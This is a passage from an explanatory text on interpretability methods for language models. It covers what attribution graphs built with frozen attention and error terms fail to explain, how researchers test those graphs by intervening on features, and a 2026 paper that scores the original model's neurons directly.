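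Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph does not show why a head attended where it did, just as word scores did not when the weights were detached. The graph also does not explain the error terms, which ensure that the replacement reproduces the original output on that prompt however bad the imitation is. Even an imitation that always returned zero would reproduce the output, because the error terms would supply everything it left out. A good imitation has small error terms, but it can still produce the right values by different steps from those in the original model.

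Anthropic's researchers therefore test their graphs by suppressing or strengthening features inside the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) detaches parts of the original model and scores that model's own neurons, which avoids the learned imitation. On the circuit benchmark, the same detached gradients also worked well for connections between whole layers and heads.
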